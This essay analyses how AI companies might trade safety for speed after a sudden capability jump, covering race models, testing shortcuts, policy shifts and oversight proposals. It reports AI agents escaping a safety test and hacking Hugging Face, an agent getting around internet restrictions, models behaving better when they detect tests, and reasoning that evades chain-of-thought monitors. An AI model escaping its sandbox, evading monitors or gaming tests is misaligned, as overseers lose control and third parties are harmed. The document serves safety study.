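Choi and colleagues show that a company that pays for only part of the harm it causes can still have the right incentives. If a safe product earns the company 1 and gives consumers an extra benefit of C, the company's incentives match society's when its liability is the total harm divided by 1 + C. For example, a company that would pay for a fifth of the harm makes the right decision if it also receives only a fifth of the benefits. This result is for a monopolist. When a company has a rival, much of its gain from a safe product is business taken from that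 rival, which is worth a lot to the company but very little to anyone else.

A capability jump might also make public trust less valuable to a company. A company whose AI systems do most of its research has less to fear from researchers who leave. Customers may stay with a developer they distrust if nobody else sells anything comparable. Governments might even want the developer to hurry. In September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause on the grounds that China wouldn't pause, and said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". A company that expects this attitude to last has less reason to fear being regulated for moving fast. But an accident with a far more capable AI could quickly change the politics.

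Companies can also shorten testing instead of skipping it. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of failing seriously, each month of testing halves that chance, and each month also brings a 5% chance that a rival ships first. With T at 50, the first month of testing reduces the expected loss from failure by 5, the second by 2.5, the third by 1.25, the fourth by about 0.6 and the fifth by about 0.3. If being first is worth 10, the expected loss from delay is 0.5 a month, so the company should test for four months. If being first is worth 30, that loss is 1.5 a month, and the company should stop after two. If being first is worth 120, the loss is 6 a month, which is more than even the first month of testing saves, so the company shouldn't test at all.

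Some outside testers told Axios in the summer of 2026 that they now got days to test a model before its release, down from weeks. Competition probably explains some of the reduction, but testers also complain about the cost of computing and having to share limited access to the model.

### A big lead makes caution cheaper

The effect of a jump on q is less obvious. If only one company knows the method, the chance that a rival ships first may be very small. With V at 100 and T at 50, if q is below 5%, the company should still test.

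Armstrong and colleagues reach a similar result in a model with several teams. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. Its safety level is the probability that the project succeeds rather than ending in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

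Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it that probability of success. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It has no reason to compete if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 means a 20% chance. Halving the enmity reduces these chances to 40% and zero.

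A lead of 1 equals the advantage a company would gain by dropping every precaution. If that would save six months, a company six months ahead of its nearest rival can take every precaution without being overtaken, even at full enmity. A three-year jump would give it six times the lead it needed. In this model, a jump that only one company gets makes that company safer.

The result reverses if the method spreads, because a company with a lead of only one month would accept an 83% chance of disaster. Several companies already own clusters big enough to train with a new method, so the compute overhang that makes the jump possible also lets rivals catch up quickly. In the earlier example, scaling a method up from a small success took about six months on an existing cluster, so if rivals learned of the method soon after its discovery, the discoverer's lead would probably be much shorter than three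 years.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. When capabilities are public, the winner takes big risks whenever the second team is close behind.

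In this model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can notice a rival speeding up and respond. This limits what we can learn from it about secrecy, and the results differ in newer models that let companies respond.

### Newer models of the race

Choi and colleagues' model is the closest to the premise because it deals with the timing of release. Two companies each choose whether to release an AI now or test it first and release it later. A safe product earns 1 per period, shared if both companies sell one, and an unsafe product costs its maker L. A company that releases a safe product first keeps a share k of the later market, where k is more than half.

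If the tests are perfect and an immediate release loses money on average, the outcome depends on the expected loss from releasing now and the gain from releasing first. That gain is the weight of later profits, times the chance that both products are safe, times k − ½. If the gain is larger than the loss, both companies release immediately, though both would earn more if they waited. If the gain is less than half the loss, both wait. In between, each company does what it expects the other to do, because companies that release together share both the market and the loss.

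The example values below assume that a failure costs three times the profit from a safe product and that the two products' risks are partly correlated (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1).

| Chance a product is unsafe | First mover's share (k) | Weight of later profits | Loss from releasing now | Gain from being first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | both wait |
| 30% | 70% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | both wait or both release |
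| 30% | 70% | 2 | 0.20 | 0.24 | both release |
| 40% | 70% | 2 | 0.60 | 0.19 | both wait |

The third row illustrates the premise. The risk is the same as in the second row, but the future is worth more, and that alone makes a rush certain instead of just possible. In the last row, a somewhat higher risk is enough to make both companies wait again.

The same work contains an argument against the premise. If tests are unreliable and both companies use similar technology, each can learn whether its own product is safe by watching what happens to its rival's, so each may prefer to let the other go first. After a jump based on one new method, the companies' risks would probably be highly correlated, so the second mover would learn a lot. The argument assumes, however, that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage.

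*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed whenever they like. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and when the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, each holds back out of self-interest, without any government involvement. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can occur.

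They then suppose each company can hide its progress for a while. In one example, a year of full-speed research raises a company's profits by 49% and cuts its rival's by 26%, and safety knowledge advances at half the top speed. If running ahead of safety carries a constant risk of disaster below about 5% a year, restraint never lasts. Above about 20%, restraint can last no matter how long the companies can hide their work. Between those values, it lasts only if hidden progress comes to light soon enough, because a company that cheats builds up a lead before its rival can react.

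Secrecy reduces the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model but makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the situation of real AI companies, which constantly watch each other and can change their plans. Armstrong and colleagues' model may be better for a capability jump too fast for companies to respond to.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how racing affects the speed and risk of AI development. In the paper's scenario, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the share of compute that all three put into research, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

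Those results depend heavily on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the competition at whatever level makes companies choose the speed assumed at the start, so the model can't show that companies will race. If they do go that fast, the model implies that most of the pressure comes from the prize for winning. Wanting profits sooner and bearing only part of the risk they create would together explain less than a tenth of it.

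Gan also found that if the whole takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, companies facing the same competition would race even harder than in the main scenario. This supports the premise, although Gan models how fast companies do research, not when they release the results.

### Google in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025

There has been no jump of the size in question, but two surprises put AI companies under similar pressure.

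Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but kept it from general use. Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google's executives told staff that wrong answers could hurt Google more than a start-up because of its reputation. Within weeks, management declared a "code red". The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned, according to an internal presentation, to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI.

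Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. An advertisement showed it making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bloomberg later reported that some employees who had tried it had asked managers not to launch it.

Google's response to ChatGPT is the best real example of what the premise describes. Google had held back to protect its reputation, then changed its mind less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was a much bigger jump in popularity than in capability, since OpenAI's underlying models had been available to programmers for some time. Google also stayed somewhat cautious, calling Bard an experiment and admitting people from a waiting list. The worst likely failure was an embarrassing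 answer. Google recovered from its embarrassment, which may have taught the industry that small failures do less damage than people fear, but this is weak evidence of how a company would treat a risk of mass harm.

The response to DeepSeek was weaker. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company released R1, a reasoning model close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, and published the weights so that anyone could run it. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, and it released o3-mini on 31 January. But he had said before R1 appeared that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away, and OpenAI published a safety evaluation with it.

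In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess its newest models, compared with months for some earlier ones. DeepSeek may have contributed to the hurry, but OpenAI was also competing with Google, Anthropic and others. DeepSeek's R1 mainly showed that a rival could do a similar job more cheaply. OpenAI could respond by cutting prices and releasing products that were nearly ready, without obviously breaking any promises to the public.

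### Promises and pauses

A change to OpenAI's policy suggests that the company expects to relax its standards under competition. In April 2025, it revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, to allow it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. After a sudden capability jump, OpenAI would have little time to meet these conditions properly.

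In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is very similar to how the leading team behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where safety depends on the size of the lead. Under this policy, a rival's breakthrough would remove Anthropic's reason to pause, and a breakthrough of its own could restore it.

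The main evidence on the other side is that OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their work after safety incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After finding that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

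These decisions cost money at a time of intense competition, so the companies do still care about safety or trust. But most of the decisions followed accidents. By then the companies knew more about the risk, and the public and the government were watching, so both Δp and T had risen. The early pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run.

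The shelved release is better evidence, because OpenAI acted on its own tests. Still, it already had Astra on the market, and an update to Astra was probably worth much less than a three-year lead. In the simple model's terms, the companies chose caution when V was around 10, and nobody knows what they would do if it were 100.

Employees of the leading AI companies have said publicly that they don't expect a company to slow down alone. In the summer of 2026, over 1,300 of them, including chief scientists of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (full text in Clark, *Import AI 467*). They warn that automated research could accelerate progress beyond what people can understand or control, and that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international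 effort to develop the tools for setting a common pace.

The letter shows that many of the people involved would like to go more slowly, and it is often taken as a sign of restraint, but it doesn't commit any company to slow down. Its description of the problem also supports the premise that companies might put fast deployment ahead of public trust. Clark sees a collective action problem, in which everyone might prefer a slower pace but nobody wants to be the only one who slows down. In September, three days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

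Later that month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. In November, Gan pointed out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Each company therefore gains as much from going faster as it did before. In Gan's scenario, making every company spend a quarter of its compute on safety reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. The accord could still help with the premise about trust, because audits make it harder for a company to release something untested without anyone noticing.

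### Keeping the breakthrough inside the company

A company with a far better method might also choose not to release anything. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects no public deployment before superintelligence. This is partly because he thinks the new kind of AI will look unimpressive until late in its development and need few chips, so its developers won't be under pressure to earn money to buy more. He adds that engineers will achieve more by improving the current version than by preparing it for customers. Concerns about safety or ethics may also delay a release, and the developers will need time to find out what they have built.

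He doubts there will be much internal deployment either, for the same reasons. In his central scenario, the system becomes superintelligent and escapes onto the internet while the developers are still testing and exploring it. The premise of fast deployment would then be false, because the company never decides to deploy anything.

Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown would be possible only if one group were far ahead, kept its algorithms very secret and used its lead for careful testing. He expects this to gain months at best. This is the same idea as the leader's caution in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but Byrnes is less optimistic about how long the lead would last.

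His case against a public release depends partly on his estimate that a few chips would be enough. If Greenblatt is right that the first version will need about 1,000 times more compute, its developers will need a large cluster. The companies with large clusters have investors and customers to satisfy, so they would want to sell something fairly soon.

A company that found a better method would still have good reasons to use it internally first. Once it released a product, rivals would know that a better method exists, and they could study what the product can do and start trying to match it. Customers would also compete with the company's own researchers for chips. And a better model speeds up research on the next one, so exclusive use could be worth more than early sales. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of exclusive use is worth 300 to the company, and that a release would bring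 in 100 but give rivals a 50% chance of catching up. The expected loss from the release is then 150, more than the 100 it would bring in.

Something like this already happens on a small scale. A few days after Astra came out, OpenAI said that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI disclosed that the model existed, but only the company could use it.

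People can't stop trusting a company because of a system they have never heard of, so a company that takes a risk in secret loses no public trust unless something visibly goes wrong. Keeping a model internal doesn't keep the public safe, either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a safety test, before any release. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, concluded that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

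A company could therefore keep its good reputation by releasing products slowly, after careful testing, while using the new method on AI research as fast as possible. This still counts as fast deployment under the premise's definition, but the company wouldn't have to choose between speed and trust, at least until an accident or a leak.

Leaks are likely in a large company. Researchers change jobs often, some have publicly resigned over safety, and a method that started in published papers can't be completely secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators based at each company, because each company would then know sooner if a rival had sped up.

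The length of the delay matters more after a breakthrough. In the earlier example, a company that secretly worked at full speed for six months would be three months of progress ahead of a rival that kept to the safe pace. If a new method produced three years of progress in the same six months, the hidden lead would be two years and nine months.

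## What a sudden jump would put at risk, and which precautions would still work

Developers and lawmakers have built most AI precautions around LLMs, so a jump from a new paradigm could happen too fast for them to keep up and make some of them useless. Chan and colleagues identify three dangers of an intelligence explosion: society can't adapt in time, people lose oversight of AI research, and checks on powerful actors weaken. A jump would bring the same dangers, but it could be a single event. If progress then returned to its old pace, society could catch up, provided nothing irreversible had happened.

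### Less time to adapt

Many defences against AI-enabled threats depend on physical work that AI can't speed up much. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer each dose of vaccine. Attackers and defenders are more evenly matched in computer security, because AI can both find flaws and write the fixes, though organisations still take time to install them.

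Suppose a country needs two years to prepare for engineered pandemics, and AI that could help cause one is three years away on the current trend. The country has a year to spare. If a new paradigm produces that AI in six months, the country is exposed for a year and a half.

The new system might also arrive before safeguards for it are ready. Developers have spent years training LLMs to refuse dangerous requests and building filters to catch what gets through. The filters might still work if the new system communicated in text. But developers would have to train the new system to refuse dangerous requests, and nobody knows whether the techniques they used on LLMs would work on it.

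### Losing oversight of the research

As AI systems take over research, people could lose the chance to catch mistakes and the expertise to recognise them. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could then "poison" the development of its successors.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 AI researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would write nearly 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand people checking this output full time could read about 10⁸ words a day, roughly one part in 10,000. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because managers don't read everything their staff write either. But Lermen projects that growth in computing capacity alone will make this fraction about 100 times smaller by 2030. A new method that needed a hundredth of the compute to run could cause the same drop immediately.

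*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the oversight that AI research needs minus the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and a company can watch them more constantly than human staff would tolerate. A sudden jump would probably widen it, because one decision to train a model could add several years' worth of capability, and even the developers would have little experience with the result.

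### Checks on power

States, companies and branches of government can check one another only while nobody can vastly outperform everyone else. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might attack first. People with secret access to a superior AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need the cooperation of fewer people to seize or keep power.

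The effect of a new paradigm depends on how much compute it needs. If it needed a huge cluster, it would strengthen the few companies and states that own one. If it ran on ten chips, it could spread widely, which would make a monopoly harder to keep but give criminals access to the technology. Byrnes expects that one AI could dominate even then, because the first to get ahead could take over more chips and use them to become more capable.

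Governments might also not know who was ahead. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an algorithm is easy to hide.

### Reasons to expect less harm

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that none of these harms is certain. AI might become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics, long before it becomes generally superhuman, which would give society time to respond. Even a generally superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. AI could also speed up safety research. And if rivals could soon copy the technology, nobody would keep a decisive lead for long.

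The physical delays would apply whatever algorithm the AI used, but they offer little protection against an AI that hacks computers or manipulates people. If Byrnes is right that the new paradigm will be able to learn almost anything once it works at all, progress in narrow fields would give less warning. Rivals would need longer to copy a secret method than a published one.

AI systems could plausibly speed up safety research, but they may speed up other research more. Lermen argues that an automated researcher can measure whether a change improves a model's coding, while nobody has a reliable score for honesty or willingness to accept correction.

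### Legal thresholds that count FLOP

Several laws apply extra scrutiny to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act will use the same figure when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

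A more efficient method could produce the same capability without reaching the thresholds. With a hundredfold gain in efficiency, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would match an LLM trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares that training run with runs from earlier examples.

| Training run | FLOP | Above the EU threshold? | Above the state thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's estimate for brain-like AI | 2 × 10²² | no | no |
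| New method with a hundredfold gain, matching a 10²⁶ LLM | 10²⁴ | no | no |
| The first version Greenblatt expects, 1,000 times less efficient than Byrnes's | 2 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| New method using a whole large cluster | 5 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes |

A company that used its whole cluster would cross every threshold, but it could make a large advance without crossing them all. With a hundredfold efficiency gain, a run just below 10²⁶ FLOP would match an LLM trained with almost 10²⁸ FLOP, about 20 times the compute of the largest run in the table.

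Ordinary progress also weakens the thresholds, but it takes more than four years to produce a hundredfold gain, which gives lawmakers time to respond. A new paradigm could have the same effect in one step.

The state laws would be more likely to apply if developers combined the new method with an LLM, as Greenblatt expects them to. Both laws count the compute used for the original model's training and for any later training, so a hybrid built on a large enough LLM would cross the threshold even if the new part needed hardly any compute.

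EU law also lets the European Commission designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training compute is below the FLOP threshold. Under the Commission's *Article 51*, it can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must also amend the threshold when algorithmic improvements make that necessary. Both powers help only if the Commission knows about the model. The criteria it must consider, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, begin with the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data set, and the training compute. A very efficient model might look harmless on all of these.

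### Tests and readable reasoning

LLMs that reason at length usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other AI systems can read it for signs of bad intentions, but this monitoring already misses a lot. Lermen reports that Anthropic's Mythos mentioned being in a test in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity found signs that it knew in 29%. A model that knows it is in a test may behave better than elsewhere.

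A different architecture might not reason in words. Researchers have already trained language models to do some of their reasoning in internal numbers, and an automated researcher might adopt this for efficiency without changing the paradigm. A system like LeCun's JEPA makes its predictions in compressed codes. Developers could still build probes for such a system, but they would have to work out again what its patterns mean.

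Safety tests would also have to change. An LLM's weights stay fixed after testing, so developers release the same model they tested. Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning might later work out something it didn't understand during the test. A company would have to keep repeating the tests for as long as the system ran, or stop it from learning once the tests were finished.

### Whether rules for data centres would help

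Byrnes thinks it would help only slightly for governments to know where every large data centre is and what it is running. If ten H100s are enough to train a superintelligence, then tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could do it once they knew how. He also sees little hope of stopping the research that would show them how, because it consists of people playing with small models and publishing the results. When the United States restricted exports of an encryption algorithm, the algorithm spread anyway, and courts found the restrictions unconstitutional.

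He adds that campaigns against LLMs could backfire, because researchers working on alternatives can say they don't like LLMs either and present their own work as the safe option.

Greenblatt replies that the first working version would probably need far more compute. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would take about 6,400 chips running for three months. That is a small part of a leading company's hardware, but a government that tracked AI chip sales could find it.

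On this view, rules for data centres would work for a while. The compute needed would have to fall 1,000-fold to reach Byrnes's figure. That would take a little over six years at the usual threefold annual rate, but less than eight months if automated researchers made progress ten times faster. The rules could therefore give governments early control of the technology, but governments would need other precautions ready by the time it ran on a few chips.

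### Whether a pause would make the jump worse

In 2023, Altman argued in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that developing powerful AI sooner would probably mean a smaller compute overhang and therefore a slower takeoff, with more time to solve safety problems and adapt. By this argument, a pause in training could be dangerous, because chips would accumulate and capability would jump when the pause ended.

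In the earlier example of a two-year cap on training runs, companies end the pause with about 11 times as much hardware. If algorithmic efficiency also kept tripling each year, it would be nine times higher by then. Together, these would raise effective compute almost a hundredfold, which equals about 1.7 years of progress at 15-fold annual growth. Companies might make up much of this in their first large training run after the pause.

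But that run would only bring them to roughly the level they would have reached by about then without a pause, after two years in which the most capable systems didn't exist. People would have less practice with intermediate systems and would face a more sudden change at the end. Whether that is worse depends on how well they used the two years.

People who favour a pause reply that it could also slow chip purchases, since companies buy many of their chips to train larger models. If the stock of chips doubled every two years, companies would end the pause with twice as much hardware instead of 11 times as much. This reply is only partly convincing in 2026, because customers already want to use existing models more than the supply of chips allows. A pause that also covered data centre construction would prevent more of the overhang, but it would cost companies and their customers much more.

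Altman's argument is weaker for a new paradigm. Chips can't run an algorithm that hasn't been discovered, so the hardware available for it at discovery grows whether or not anyone pauses, and grows fastest while companies are racing. Racing would reduce this overhang only if it sped up the discovery enough to outweigh the extra chips.

A badly designed pause could still make a jump worse. If governments limited only large training runs, researchers might turn to alternative methods they could test on small ones. Somebody could then find the new method during the pause and have more chips to use when the pause ended.

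Each side therefore needs several assumptions:

- Altman's side has to assume that chip purchases would continue during a pause, that companies could put the extra chips to use quickly afterwards, and that people learn more from steadily improving systems than from extra time.
- Supporters of a pause have to assume that governments could enforce it for long enough, and that safety researchers could do useful work without more capable models to study. For a new paradigm, they also have to assume that this work would apply to a method nobody has seen yet.

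I don't think either set is obviously right.

 The last assumption on each side is the hardest to check, because it concerns how people would use the time.

### Proposals that might still work

Most of the current proposals apply to large AI companies. None would do much to restrain a small group with a few chips, because it could ignore the rules without anyone noticing. Their effect on a large company that makes the discovery and keeps it secret is harder to judge.

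**Reporting on automated research.** Chan and colleagues want companies to give governments and auditors standard figures on how much of their research AI systems do and how quickly their algorithms improve. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that governments collect some figures confidentially, such as how companies divide their compute and how often AI systems try to subvert controls. Most of these figures would hardly change if one team had a good idea. Companies could instead report how any new method performs at several model sizes, since a steep scaling curve may show up in small models before the method does anything impressive. Such reporting would reveal a secret discovery only if the company was honest or an employee spoke up. SB 53 makes it a little more likely that an employee would speak up, because it extends protection for whistleblowers.

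**Review before internal deployment.** Outside experts would test a system before the company could use it for its own research. Current law falls short of this. The EU's rules cover only models on the EU market and exclude those still in research, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. California goes further by requiring large developers to send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But this applies only to models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the company does the assessing. Chan and colleagues, who cite Kwon and Casper's *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation* (2026), conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal AI research or don't specify what companies must report.

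Even a strict review could come too late, because the system might become dangerous while its developers were still testing it, as Byrnes expects. The review would have to happen before the large training run.

A capability-based trigger would apply a rule to any system that does AI research above a certain level, however little compute it took to train. This fixes the main fault of FLOP thresholds, and in principle it covers small developers too. But a regulator can't test a model it doesn't know exists, so the trigger would work on a secret discovery only if combined with inspections or a duty to report.

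**Limits on scaling up.** Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capabilities can rise in a given period. For a new method, a regulator could limit the compute for each training run to a fixed multiple of the previous run's and require tests in between. The multiple would have to be small, because if the method improved as quickly as Go programs did, by 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, a single tenfold step could cross much of the human range. A threefold step would improve performance by 1 to 2 standard deviations. Going from 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in threefold steps would take eight steps, or 16 months if each took two months.

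If the method needed little enough compute, a company could easily evade the limit by hiding the runs among its ordinary experiments. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could misuse such powers to slow every company except its favourite.

**Embedded evaluators.** Outside inspectors would work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Amodei called for third-party evaluators in September 2026, along with an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that Europe had already written much of this into law in August 2025. Of the five proposals, this one is the most likely to catch a secret discovery, because evaluators can talk to staff and see where the compute goes. They would need access to experimental projects as well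 as finished models, and they could still miss a small team using a few chips.

Some precautions depend less on finding out about the discovery in time. Chan and colleagues suggest running certain tests on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. An air gap would restrain a new kind of AI as well as it would restrain an LLM, though a capable system might still persuade somebody to help it. A small group could afford this too, but its members would have to take the danger seriously to do it. Governments can write emergency plans and fund medical countermeasures without knowing what kind of AI they will face.

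Byrnes wants researchers to work out how to align and contain brain-like AI while it still looks irrelevant, because he expects there will be no time later. He studies the brain for clues to how such a system would behave. If the next paradigm is not brain-like, much of that work might not apply.
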